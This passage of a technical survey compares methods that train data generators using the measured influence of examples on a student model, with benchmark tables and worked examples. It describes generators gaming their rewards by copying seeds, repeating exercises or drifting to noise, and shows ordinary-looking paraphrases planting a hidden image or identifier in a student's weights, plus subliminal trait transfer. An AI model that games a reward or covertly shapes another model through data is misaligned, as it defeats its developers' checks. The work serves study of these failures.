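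To test the trained generator, Li and colleagues used it to write 10,000 examples and trained a student from scratch on them. GPT-4 Turbo compared this student's answers with those of a baseline student trained on the untuned generator's data. The baseline's win rate is 50% by definition. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's preference for longer answers. MT-Bench is a separate test of conversation.

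| Source of the 8B student's data | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | 50% | 50% | 6.49 |
| GPT-4o | 56.4% | 55.0% | 5.92 |
| Trained generator, one round | 58.6% | 54.9% | 6.90 |
| Trained generator, two rounds | 60.2% | 56.8% | 7.09 |

The trained generator clearly beats the untuned version. Its lead over GPT-4o is less certain, because their length-controlled scores are level after one round and 1.8 points apart after two. With a student of 1.1 billion parameters, the two sources tied at 55.0%. The 8B student's scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests changed little. On graduate-level science questions, for example, it scored 31.9% with the untuned generator's data and 31.2% with the trained generator's.

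The seeds shown to the generator and the reference data used to measure influence both came from the Alpaca GPT-4 dataset, so the generator saw samples of the material on which it would be scored. When Li and colleagues took the seeds from Open Assistant instead, the win rate after one round fell from 58.6% to 54.8%, which removed almost half of the lead. Some of that drop may be unrelated to the reward, since any generator could write less relevant exercises when its seeds resemble the test less.

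Li and colleagues also ran the same procedure with only the score used to form the pairs changed. The win rate was 58.6% with measured influence, 55.0% with the student's training loss on each example, and 54.9% with ratings by GPT-4o. This is good evidence that measuring influence added something the two proxies did not. Using the most influential half of the examples as new seeds, without training the generator, gave 48.1%, slightly worse than doing nothing.

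The trained generator wrote longer instructions and fewer simple requests to translate or summarise. One instruction with positive influence was to find the most efficient way to transport a package across a city, given traffic, distance and cost. One with negative influence was to translate a sentence about a hotel room.

Scoring an example took about 13.4 seconds with the 8B student, mostly to load the weights, take the step and run the student on the reference set. Scoring 10,000 examples would take about 37 hours on one machine, though the work can be split across several. The scores also go out of date. The share of upcoming examples with positive influence shrank as a student trained, so an example that would have helped at the start might be useless or harmful later.

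### OPTIMSYN: accounting for the optimiser

Scoring examples with gradients avoids updating, testing and restoring the student for each one, but a calculation based on plain gradient descent assumes a different update from the one made by Adam, which developers usually use to train language models. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the weight in proportion to m/√v. A weight whose gradients are usually small therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are usually large.

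Adam can reverse the value of an example. Suppose the example's gradient is (10, −1) and the feedback gradient is (1, 4). Their inner product is 10 − 4 = 6, so a small step of plain gradient descent on the example would help the student. On Adam's first step, m/√v reduces each coordinate to its sign, giving (1, −1). The inner product is then 1 − 4 = −3, so a small step on the same example would harm the student.

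*OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores an example by the cosine between the feedback gradient and the direction in which Adam would move the student. Adam's running averages come from a short warm-up in which the student trains on a tenth of an initial batch of synthetic data.

The generator, Qwen3-235B, stays fixed, while a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, learns to write rubrics for it. A rubric is a set of requirements for one question and answer based on a source document. For a text on medieval hospitals, one rubric required questions that make the generator compare small hospices with large civic hospitals. The rubric writer produces five rubrics per document, the generator writes one question and answer from each, and GRPO compares the five influence scores. Output that fails basic format and safety checks receives a small penalty.

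This arrangement lets a developer use a generator without access to its weights. Students also improved on most benchmarks when Fan and colleagues replaced Qwen3-235B with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, a rubric's reward depends partly on how the generator happens to respond to it, which Fan and colleagues say can make training unstable.

To check the influence score against real training, they drew random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 synthetic examples, trained a student on each subset, and compared its accuracy with the subset's total influence. A fitted curve explained 57% of the variation in accuracy for the smaller subsets and 54% for the larger ones. Influence is therefore a useful guide to a dataset's value, but it leaves almost half of the variation unexplained.

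They also trained rubric writers on three proxy rewards based on text quality. Averaged over six medical benchmarks, an 8B student scored 45.3% before training, between 47.8% and 50.1% with the proxies, and 53.4% with influence. The feedback questions came from the test portion of MedQA, one of the six benchmarks, so the MedQA score is not a fair test. Without MedQA, the average is 52.3% with influence and 49.7% with the best proxy.

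They also reimplemented Montessori-Instruct, the method of Li and colleagues, with a smaller generator that both methods shared. The student averaged 45.1% after one round of Montessori-Instruct, about the same as before training, and 48.3% after two. With OPTIMSYN it averaged 50.2%. Two-round Montessori-Instruct scored higher than OPTIMSYN on MedQA, the contaminated benchmark, so that benchmark doesn't explain OPTIMSYN's lead.

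### CompassPlay: rewarding the cosine

*CompassPlay* scores each task by the plain cosine between g and G, without accounting for the optimiser. As in the reimplementation of SOAR, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B both writes programming tasks and solves them. For each task with a verified answer, g is the gradient of the model's loss on that answer. G is the average gradient on the correct solutions to 32 problems from the MATH training set. The model never sees those problems when it writes tasks, and it never trains on them. The program recomputes both gradients as the model changes, so the scores reflect which tasks would help it at that point in training.

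A task can earn the cosine reward only if the model solves it in some but not all of eight attempts. This excludes mastered tasks with tiny gradients, which might otherwise earn the reward.

The comparison was with AZR, a self-play method that rewards difficulty, measured as the share of failed attempts. Both methods had the same restriction on which tasks qualify. A third version trained the model only to solve tasks. The table gives average accuracy over the last quarter of training, with standard deviations where there were three runs.

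| Training | Three coding benchmarks | Five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solving only (one run) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Reward for difficulty | 56.9% ± 0.7 | 47.7% ± 1.1 |
| Reward for the cosine | 58.4% ± 0.2 | 50.4% ± 2.9 |

The cosine reward gained 1.5 points over the difficulty reward in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. The coding gain is smaller but more convincing, because the mathematics scores varied by more than 2.7 points. On MATH500, which comes from the same source as the feedback problems, the run that trained only the solver scored highest, at 66.1%, compared with 63.3% for the cosine reward and 60.7% for the difficulty reward. One would expect the cosine reward to help most on this benchmark, so the result leaves some doubt about whether it steered the tasks towards the feedback problems or improved them more generally, though a single run is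 weak evidence.

Computing the gradients added about 57 seconds to each training step on eight GPUs, raising the total from 163 seconds to 222. With equal compute, the cosine reward was behind in both coding and mathematics at 40 GPU-hours and ahead by only 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics at 69 GPU-hours, so its advantage depends on training for long enough.

A separate pair of runs compared the cosine with the inner product. The inner product run led in mathematics for much of training, but its accuracy peaked midway on both sets of benchmarks and then declined. The cosine run was still improving at the end. Over the last quarter, it led by 58.3% to 56.0% in coding and by 48.1% to 45.2% in mathematics. One would expect this if the inner product had led the generator to produce longer gradients instead of better-aligned ones. But there was only one run of each, and accuracy alone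 can't confirm the cause.

Both of those runs used policy gradients, which match how the model learns to solve tasks. The main experiment used the gradient of the loss on a written solution, though the model is never trained that way. This gradient still worked better at equal compute. Policy gradients are noisy and need many sampled attempts, and a full run with them took 161 GPU-hours instead of 93.

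*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the cosine of policy gradients to tasks in which a model repairs real software. After three rounds, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 50.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of such repairs, up from 42.6%. A competing self-play method reached 47.0%. The system also gave the generator summaries of the model's past failures, so these results don't show how much the reward contributed.

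The reward formula multiplies the cosine by 1 for a valid task and by 0 for an invalid one. A valid task that would push the student in the wrong direction has a negative cosine, so it gets a lower reward than a task that doesn't run. Giving invalid tasks a fixed reward below -1, the lowest possible cosine, would fix this flaw.

### The Dataset Policy Gradient

All of these language-model methods score an example as though the student would train on it alone, so they badly overvalue repeated examples. Suppose a generator writes ten copies of the practice point a = 2, b = 6 for the one-weight student. Training on one copy lowers the feedback loss from 2 to 0.72, so each copy scores 1.28. The ten scores add up to 12.8, although the loss can fall by at most 2.

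The metagradient puts the same question at the end of training. Once the student has trained on all ten copies, giving one of them slightly more weight lowers the loss at a rate of only about 0.0001, so every copy earns next to nothing. This is the quantity that Thrush and colleagues use as each example's reward, in a method they call the Dataset Policy Gradient. One round works as follows:

1. The generator writes several paraphrases of each article in a batch.
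2. A student starts from its original weights and trains on the paraphrases, each with weight 1.
3. The program computes τ<sub>i</sub>, the metagradient of the student's score Φ with respect to the weight of paraphrase i.
4. GRPO treats τ<sub>i</sub> as the reward for paraphrase i and updates the generator.

Step 2 could use a separate student for each group of paraphrases. Thrush and colleagues usually pooled all the groups into one training run, which was faster and made little difference to the results.

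Importance weighting explains why a derivative with respect to weights can train a model that writes text. Suppose an update would make the generator write a certain paraphrase 10% more often. Instead of sampling new data, one can keep the old data and give that paraphrase a weight of 1.1. In general, paraphrase x<sub>i</sub> gets the weight π<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)/π<sub>θ₀</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>), where θ<sub>0</sub> are the generator's current parameters. At θ<sub>0</sub> the weight is 1 and its derivative is ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>). The chain rule then gives

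$$\nabla_\theta F'=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i\tau_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_i)\Big]$$

which is an ordinary policy gradient with a separate reward for every example. F′ is the expected score when the weights change and the data stays the same. The developer wants to improve F, the expected score when the generator actually writes new data.

F and F′ differ because a heavier example is not quite the same as a more frequent one. If a paraphrase makes up 1% of the data, doubling either its weight or its frequency doubles its average contribution to the student's gradient. But doubling the frequency also doubles its contribution to the average squared gradient, while doubling the weight quadruples it. The student's training is therefore noisier under F′. The theorem of Thrush and colleagues bounds the resulting error in the generator's update:

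$$\|\nabla F-\nabla F'\|=O\big(\eta^{1/4}B^{-1/2}+\sqrt{\eta T}\big)$$

Here η is the student's learning rate, B its batch size and T its number of steps. The error shrinks with larger batches and lower learning rates, and the bound loosens as the student trains for longer. The O hides constants of unknown size, so a developer can't use the formula to judge whether the error is acceptable in a particular run. The formula also leaves out the noise from sampling a limited number of paraphrases.

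The proof assumes that the student uses plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam, and that the generator uses a basic policy gradient instead of GRPO. It also assumes that the student's loss is smooth and convex, but a language model's loss is not convex. The theorem gives a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't cover any of the experiments.

### Why only Adam worked

In those experiments, the method met its targets only when the student inside the reward calculation used Adam. The targets included making the student's weights form a small image and lowering its loss on text in another language. Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates for SGD without success, while Adam worked without such a search. With SGD and a single step, the metagradient is essentially the inner product of the first-order estimate. With Adam, it also reflects how the optimiser rescales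 each weight. This rescaling can change whether a piece of text helps or harms, as the example with the gradient (10, −1) showed.

The failure of SGD was not total. In the language experiments, the generator had instructions to paraphrase English articles, and its reward depended on the student's loss on stories in, say, Spanish. Only the generator trained with Adam reliably switched to the right language. Thrush and colleagues then trained new students, all with Adam, on 10 million tokens from each generator and measured their perplexity on Spanish text. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

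| Source of the training text | Perplexity on Spanish text |
|---|---|
| No further training | 204 |
| Untuned generator | 218 |
| Generator given one reward per dataset | 229 |
| Generator trained on metagradients, SGD | 54 |
| Generator trained on metagradients, Adam | 31 |

The metagradients computed with SGD were therefore quite informative, even though the text was not in Spanish. The generator in the third row was rewarded with the student's score after training on a whole dataset with Adam. Its data was no better than the untuned generator's, which supports scoring examples separately.

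Thrush and colleagues conjecture that a similar theorem holds for Adam. The evidence comes from unusual targets and includes no direct test of whether a student gets better at solving problems. Still, it gives reason to doubt scores that ignore the optimiser, including the plain cosine.

Differentiating through more steps also helped. With Adam, Thrush and colleagues compared rewards from 1, 8 and 96 student steps, keeping the total number of generated examples equal, and always tested the data by training a student for 96 steps. Longer runs gave somewhat better and more stable results, and only the 96-step reward produced a perfect image, on its second attempt. Although the theorem's bound loosens with T, these results don't contradict it. The bound compares two ways of changing the data for a run of fixed length, whereas a one-step reward measures the result of a one-step run instead of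 the 96-step run used in the test.

The 96-step runs used GPT-2, because training the larger Llama student for more than one step required too many computing resources. In the largest experiment, each generator update used 98,304 paraphrases. Driss and colleagues reduce the resources needed for bigger models by dividing training into a few segments and differentiating through one segment at a time.

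### Cost, credit and what each estimate ignores

| Method | Work needed for the reward | What receives its own reward | What the estimate ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training copies of the student | Several short training runs per batch | A whole batch | Differences between examples in a batch |
| Pham and colleagues | One pass over labelled data after a step that the student takes anyway | A batch of labels | Effects after the next step |
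| Li and colleagues | One update and one test per example, about 13 seconds for an 8B student | Each example, as helpful or harmful | The size of the effect, other examples and later steps |
| Fan and colleagues | One gradient per example, plus a warm-up for Adam's averages | Each rubric, through one example | Curvature, gradient length, other examples and changes in the student after the warm-up |
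| *CompassPlay* | One gradient per example, about 57 seconds per training step on eight processors | Each example | The optimiser, curvature, gradient length and other examples |
| Thrush and colleagues | One student run and a backward pass through it for all the examples | Each example | Large changes in the data, and anything after the differentiated steps |

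## Generators that repeat themselves or make the task easy

Once a generator has found a useful exercise, it may get more reward by repeating it than by looking for another. Suppose a student model makes two kinds of error. It fails to change a term's sign when moving it across an equation, and correcting this would add 4 points to its score on the feedback set. It also misreads percentages, and correcting that would add 3 points. The generator writes ten exercises, all near-copies of one problem that corrects the sign error.

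The ten copies together are worth 4 points to the student. What the generator earns for them depends on how the developer assigns credit.

| Credit rule | Ten copies | Nine copies and a percentage problem |
|---|---|---|
| Score each exercise alone, from the same starting student | 4 each, 40 in total | 39 in total |
| Score the whole batch | 4 for the batch | 7 for the batch |
| Leave out one exercise at a time and see how far the gain drops | 0 each | 3 for the percentage problem, 0 for each copy |

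Montessori-Instruct, OPTIMSYN and *CompassPlay* score each exercise independently of the others, so the generator earns the most reward by writing the single highest-scoring exercise every time. Including the percentage problem would nearly double the student's real gain but lower the total reward.

Scoring the whole batch correctly measures the student's total improvement, so the mixed batch earns more. But in SOAR, every exercise receives its batch's reward, so eight redundant copies would earn 7 points each, the same as the two exercises that improved the student. The generator's only loss from repeating itself is the improvement that other exercises would have brought.

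Leave-one-out scoring encourages exercises that nothing else in the batch can replace. But ten copies of the sign exercise earn nothing, even though a single copy would have earned the full 4 points, so the generator has no incentive to write it at all. The metagradient has much the same weakness. The Shapley value, a fairer rule from game theory, averages each exercise's contribution over every order in which the batch could be put together. The first copy in any order adds 4 points and the rest add nothing, so each copy earns 0.4 points. But calculating it exactly for ten exercises requires training a separate student on each of 1,023 combinations.

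Generators don't always repeat themselves. SOAR's generator kept nearly all the variety of the untrained model, while generators rewarded for difficulty lost most of it. In *OpenSIR* (2025), where a model learns by setting itself problems, the problems clustered in a few narrow areas when the reward didn't include diversity.

### Copying the theorem in the prompt

The clearest case of copying comes from an experiment in *CompassPlay* on proving theorems in Lean, a language whose compiler checks every step of a proof. The student had 3,323 target theorems to prove. For each exercise, the generator was given a seed, a theorem the student had already proved, and wrote a new statement. The reward was again the cosine between two gradients, but there was no separate feedback set, so one gradient came from the student's proofs of the new statement and the other from its proof of the seed.

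A generator can match the seed's gradient most easily by copying the seed. Of the eligible statements, which the student could prove sometimes but not too easily, 96% were near-copies by iteration 75, sharing more than 80% of their distinct tokens with the seed. Under a reward for difficulty, the share of near-copies fell below 1% by iteration 40. In an audit at iteration 39 of the cosine run, 77.5% of the statements were identical to their seeds except for spacing and the names of theorems and variables.

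The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor:

$$r=\cos(g,G)\times(1-J)$$

Here g and G are the two gradients, and J is the number of distinct tokens that the statement and its seed share, divided by the number that appear in either. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and J = 0.9 earns 0.095, while a more original theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and J = 0.3 earns 0.28. With this factor, near-copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to iteration 150.

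The next table compares each reward with the difficulty reward. The last column averages the difference in theorems solved over iterations 15 to 115.

| Reward | Near-copies at iteration 115 | Theorems solved, compared with the difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine alone | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty alone | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

By iteration 150, the student had solved 2,031 targets (61.1%) with the combined reward and 2,010 (60.5%) with the difficulty reward. Each method ran only once, so a difference of 21 theorems could easily be luck. The combined reward also reached the difficulty reward's final total with 40% fewer GPU-hours. That saving could reflect the same small lead, because new proofs come slowly late in training and a lead of a few theorems can amount to dozens of iterations. The evidence of copying is much stronger, because luck can't plausibly explain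 the difference between a rate of 96% and one below 1%.

Copying also did less harm than one might expect. The student with the cosine reward alone still did about as well as the one with the difficulty reward, probably because attempting the unsolved target theorems directly in every iteration gave it enough other practice.

A novelty factor takes almost no computing time, but it can reward differences that don't matter. When novelty was the only reward, the generator wrote no copies, but its student solved fewer theorems than with the difficulty reward. The factor also compares a statement only with its own seed, so it would not stop a generator from writing the same theorem for many seeds. Keeping the feedback problems out of the prompt, as in *CompassPlay*'s coding experiments, prevents the generator from copying them.

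### Remembering earlier batches

A repetition penalty that covers only the current batch leaves the generator free to repeat questions from earlier batches. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in R-Zero, a self-play system that uses a proxy reward. R-Zero favours questions on which about half of the student's attempts agree, and it penalises questions whose wording resembles others in the batch. During training, the generator returned to questions from earlier rounds, even though a falling penalty made the questions appear more varied. Questions with new wording also often needed the same method. For example, a puzzle about counting chickens and rabbits needs the same equations as one about cars and wheels.

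One remedy is to keep a memory of past questions and compare new questions with them by method instead of wording. A 7-billion-parameter model turns each question into a short program with generic variable names, and a smaller model turns the program into a vector. The generator receives a penalty if this vector is too close to any one stored question or to the stored questions on average. To prevent forgetting, the student gets 30% of its training questions from the memory.

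With a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds was 49.1% for R-Zero and 50.7% for R-Diverse. R-Zero usually stopped improving or declined after that point, while R-Diverse reached 52.6% after five rounds. R-Diverse needs two extra models to process every question, and it has to search a growing memory. The experiments don't show how much a memory would add to an improvement reward. Such a reward is already lower for a skill the student has learned, provided the student keeps its training.

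A memory can also be part of the reward. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained a generator called EpiGen with no held-out problems. Epiplexity measures how much learnable structure a dataset contains. They estimate it from the area between the student's loss curve during training and its final loss. The estimate is low for repetitive text, because the loss falls almost at once, and for random text, because the loss never falls.

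The generator and the student both started as GPT-2. In each round, the generator wrote a batch of 32 passages and the student took ten training steps on them. The reward was the fall in the student's loss on the new batch and 16 randomly chosen earlier batches. Su and colleagues compared EpiGen with a version that measured the loss only on the new batch, and with a generator rewarded for text that GPT-2 finds predictable.

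| Source of the text | Perplexity under the original GPT-2 | Repeated four-token sequences | Student's perplexity on real web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 25.4 | 3.4% | |
| Untrained generator | 63.1 | 1.6% | 26.6 |
| EpiGen, with memory | 58.2 | 0.7% | 27.4 |
| The same reward without memory | 169.7 | 0.2% | 29.0 |
| Reward for predictable text | 5.8 | 46.8% | 32.9 |

The version without memory turned adversarial, and its text approached random noise, with a perplexity nearly seven times that of real text and hardly any repeated phrases. Surprising text starts with a high loss, so ten training steps on the same passages can lower it a lot, but memorising one random string doesn't help the student predict another. With the memory, 16 of the 17 batches in the test are other texts, so training on a batch has to improve the student's predictions on those texts too.

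This near-noise repeats itself less than any other text in the table, so a check for repetition would have rated it best. The generator rewarded for predictable text failed in the opposite way. Nearly half of the four-token sequences it wrote had already appeared in the same passage.

The memory kept EpiGen's text natural, but its benefit to the student is less clear. A student that had never trained on synthetic text had a perplexity of 24.7 on web text, better than any student that had. After fine-tuning on seven language tasks, EpiGen's student averaged 76.7 and the student trained on near-noise averaged 76.3, a difference within the variation between runs. The student's perplexity on web text improved steadily as Su and colleagues replaced more of the remembered text with real web pages, but a memory made entirely of real text is in effect a feedback set.

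Testing on the remembered batches takes roughly as much computation as the student's ten training steps, because the student has to process all 17 batches before and after training.

### Quick gains in a short training run

Short training runs favor a generator that repeats itself. Suppose ten exercises each address a separate error worth 4 points, and the student needs five updates on an exercise to correct the error. In a run of ten updates, a batch with one copy of each exercise corrects nothing and earns zero, while a batch with five copies each of two exercises earns 8 points. After 50 updates, the varied batch would have earned 40 points and the repetitive one still only 8.

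The reward favors easy exercises in the same way. Practicing the answer format may raise the student's score within ten updates, while learning a new method of solving geometry problems may bring no gain for a hundred.

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed how much this preference for quick gains can harm training when a program chooses a student's learning rate. The student's loss is like a long, narrow valley with the best weights at the far end. Noise in the training data makes the weights bounce between the steep sides. Lowering the learning rate stops the bouncing at once, so the loss drops, but it also slows progress along the valley floor. A program that looks only a few steps ahead will therefore lower the rate far too early.

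In a simulated problem with 1,000 dimensions and 250 training steps, choosing the learning rate and momentum at each step to minimise the next loss gave a final loss of 63.86. The best fixed settings gave 42.19, and a schedule planned for the whole run gave 4.25. In another experiment, a small network trained on handwritten digits for 20,000 steps. A schedule chosen to give the best result after 100 steps ended with a training loss more than a thousand times that of a schedule chosen for the full run, although the difference in classification errors was smaller.

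The bias needs both noise and uneven curvature, and ordinary neural network training has both. In the simulated problem, looking one step ahead gave the best schedule when there was no noise or when curvature was equal in every direction. The experiments didn't involve generated data, so they don't measure how much a data generator would lose to this bias, but a short student run creates the same preference for whatever improves fastest.

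The direct remedy is a longer inner loop, but it takes much more compute. At the speeds reported in *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation of SOAR, extending each student run from 10 updates to 100 would increase the time for 20 generator updates from 109 GPU-hours to about 800. Each batch would also need more exercises. At eight problems per update, the longer run would go through a batch of 64 more than twelve times instead of just over once, and the student might start to memorise the answers.

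Even 100 updates may be too few, as they were for the learning rate, although the right number depends on what the data teaches. Training the starting student on the answer format beforehand takes less compute, and it means that drilling the format no longer earns the generator any reward.

### Students that improve under random rewards

Sometimes the quickest way to improve a student model is to bring out a habit it already has. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with randomly assigned rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

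During this training, the share of answers in which the model reasoned by writing computer code rose from 65% to over 90%, although it could not run the code. Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that this favours habits the model already has. Random rewards often did not improve the Llama and OLMo models they tried, which lacked a similarly useful habit.

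Later papers dispute the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the cause is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest of the text for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated calculation problems, the model improved steadily only when its answers were marked correctly.

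Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful. They found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models too. They attribute the gains to stronger models writing fewer wrong answers, so that random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that explanation with two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more carefully chosen data. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random marks, 16 times each. When the earlier version had written the answers, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 and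 the later version gained 13.7. The number of wrongly rewarded answers was the same for both, so it can't account for the difference. Contamination can't be the whole explanation either, because the test problems were synthetic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, treats the question as open.

Whatever the cause, a student like this can make worthless data look useful. If any batch of mathematics questions raised its score by 20 points, that shared gain would cancel out in the generator's update, which compares the batches within a round. But SOAR promotes the student whenever the average gain exceeds one point, so it would count every batch as a success.

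Comparisons between batches can also go wrong if some wording draws out the useful habit more strongly than other wording. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. A generator could therefore earn high rewards by including a helpful phrase in otherwise useless exercises.

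A developer can test for this by training another copy of the student on the same questions with random marks. If that copy gains nearly as much, the reference answers contributed little. Running this check on every batch would double the number of student runs.

### Updating the student between rounds

If the student retains what it learns, the generator can't keep earning rewards for the same lesson. In the sign error example, the first copy earns 4 points, the next copy earns nothing, and a percentage problem earns 3. Drilling the answer format or drawing out a hidden habit also earns rewards only until the student has changed.

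Sundaram and colleagues tested SOAR with and without promotion of the student, and promotion produced better generators. In one run, the first promoted batch included word problems about the area of a garden path and the chance of drawing a coloured item from a bag. As the student advanced, the exercises became mostly short equations from algebra and calculus. Nobody had told the generator to change subject, but a single run can't show that promotion caused the change.

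Updating the student takes little extra computation, but each round has to wait for the previous one to finish. Later gains tend to be smaller, and SOAR lengthened its student runs from 10 updates to as many as 20 as promotions accumulated. Because each new batch only has to help a student that has already trained on the earlier ones, the later exercises may be of little use to a student with different prior training.

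## Data that helps only the student that scored it

When a generator is rewarded for improving a scoring student, the improvement may depend on that student's particular weights, architecture or optimiser. The data is overfitted to the scoring student if it helps that student in this way but does little for a fresh one.

Suppose two students initially answer 1 to both a practice question and a feedback question. The right answer to the feedback question is 2. One student uses a single weight for both answers, while the other uses a separate weight for each. The generator supplies the practice question with the answer 2, and both students take one step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1. Their practice answers rise to 1.1. In the student with the shared weight, the feedback answer also rises to 1.1, and the loss on the feedback question falls from 0.5 to 0.405. In the student with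 separate weights, the feedback answer stays at 1.

Even if the practice question is unrelated to the feedback question, the generator still earns a reward when the student with the shared weight scores it. The two students gave identical answers before training, so no test of their abilities would have revealed the difference.

### Telling overfitting from good tailoring

Data that suits a student's level can also fail to help other students. An exercise on adding fractions may help a beginner a great deal and do nothing for a student that can already add them, but it is still useful to a developer who wants a beginner's course. The developer can distinguish this from overfitting by trying the data on a different model that starts at the same level. In the invented figures below, each entry is the student's gain from the trained generator's data minus its gain from the same amount of the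 untrained generator's data.

| Kind of data | Scoring student | Different model at the same level | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful to most students | 6 points | 6 points | 5 points |
| Suited to beginners | 6 points | 6 points | 0 points |
| Overfitted to the scoring student | 6 points | 0 points | 0 points |

Testing on the stronger model doesn't distinguish the last two rows, but testing on the different model at the same level does. Subtracting the untrained generator's result accounts for some models learning less than others from any small dataset.

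To find a model at the same level, the developer should compare students topic by topic, because two students can both score 20% and fail for different reasons. If one misreads percentages and the other drops minus signs, even good exercises on percentages would help only the first. The developer should also use several students for the comparison if possible.

### A picture in a student's weights

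Thrush and colleagues show most clearly how much ordinary-looking text can change one particular student. They used the Dataset Policy Gradient to train a Wikipedia paraphraser whose text would leave a pattern in GPT-2's output weights, the table of numbers that converts the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token.

They chose a square of 21 by 21 weights in one corner of the table. After training, a weight that had risen counted as one colour and a weight that had fallen as the other. The generator's task was to make the square match a QR code by minimising

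$$\text{mean}\,\ln\!\left(1+e^{-20\,Y\,\Delta W}\right)$$

where Y is +1 or −1 for each pixel of the code and ΔW is the change in the corresponding weight. A weight that doesn't move contributes 0.69, and the contribution shrinks as the weight moves in the right direction. After 200 updates to the generator, training GPT-2 on its paraphrases produced a QR code that could be scanned. Thrush and colleagues ran this experiment only once and did not separately test the generator on new articles.

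Paraphrases can do this because each training text slightly changes the output weights for every token, including tokens that don't appear in the text. The direction of the change depends on the model's internal state, which depends on the text's wording. Over 98,304 paraphrases, the effects of a slight but consistent bias in wording can add up and determine whether a given weight ends up higher or lower.

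The other experiments used the same paraphrasing task with different targets.

| Target | Scoring student | Generator's text after training | Result on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR code in the output weights | GPT-2 | Paraphrases | Not reported |
| A 6-by-7-pixel image of "67" in the output weights | GPT-2 | Readable paraphrases | Not reported |
| Smaller output weights overall (a lower norm) | GPT-2 | Mostly gibberish | Not reported |
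| Lower loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian stories | Llama 3.2 Instruct | Text in the target language | Worked on Llama 3.2 Base |
| Lower loss on one 32-character identifier | Llama 3.2 Instruct | The identifier, then unrelated algebra | Not reported |

Someone reading the data would have noticed a problem with the generator trained to shrink the weights, because its text had largely stopped making sense by update 48 of 120. They would probably not have noticed one with the generator trained to draw "67", which was still writing a coherent biography of a rally co-driver at the end of its training.

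There is little reason to expect the findings about GPT-2's weights to transfer to other networks. One side of the square corresponds to 21 of GPT-2's internal dimensions, and a network trained from a different random start has no matching dimensions in those positions.

The identifier experiment shows how much information the rewards can convey. The identifier did not appear in any of the prompts or in the generator's early output. By update 109 the generator was writing zeros separated by hyphens, by update 159 it had most of the characters, and by update 209 it was writing the whole identifier.

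For the language experiments, Thrush and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 Base on 10 million tokens from each generator. The table shows Llama's perplexity (lower is better) on stories in the target language.

| Training text for Llama 3.2 Base | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 163.0 | 65.1 | 89.3 |
| Untuned generator | 89.5 | 144.8 | 59.5 | 82.8 |
| Generator trained on metagradients, SGD | 61.3 | 33.6 | 30.6 | 53.7 |
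| Generator trained on metagradients, Adam | 35.0 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 24.0 |
| Real stories in the language | 30.4 | 14.3 | 14.5 | 18.7 |

The gains carried over to a second model, to different training software and to much longer training than the single step used to compute the rewards. This is a fairly easy test of transfer, though, because Llama 3.2 Instruct is Llama 3.2 Base with further training, and Spanish text should help almost any model with Spanish.

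The SGD row is harder to explain because that generator's text was not in the target language. The generator may have learned the style of the stories. The generator trained with Adam on Spanish was already writing story-like dialogue in English before it switched languages.

### Traits that pass through numbers

A similar effect can appear without anyone optimising the data. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a source model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides numbers and train a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

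Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended largely on whether the source model and the student shared a base model. Their explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output on any subject tends to move its weights towards the other's, which also changes its answers on other subjects.

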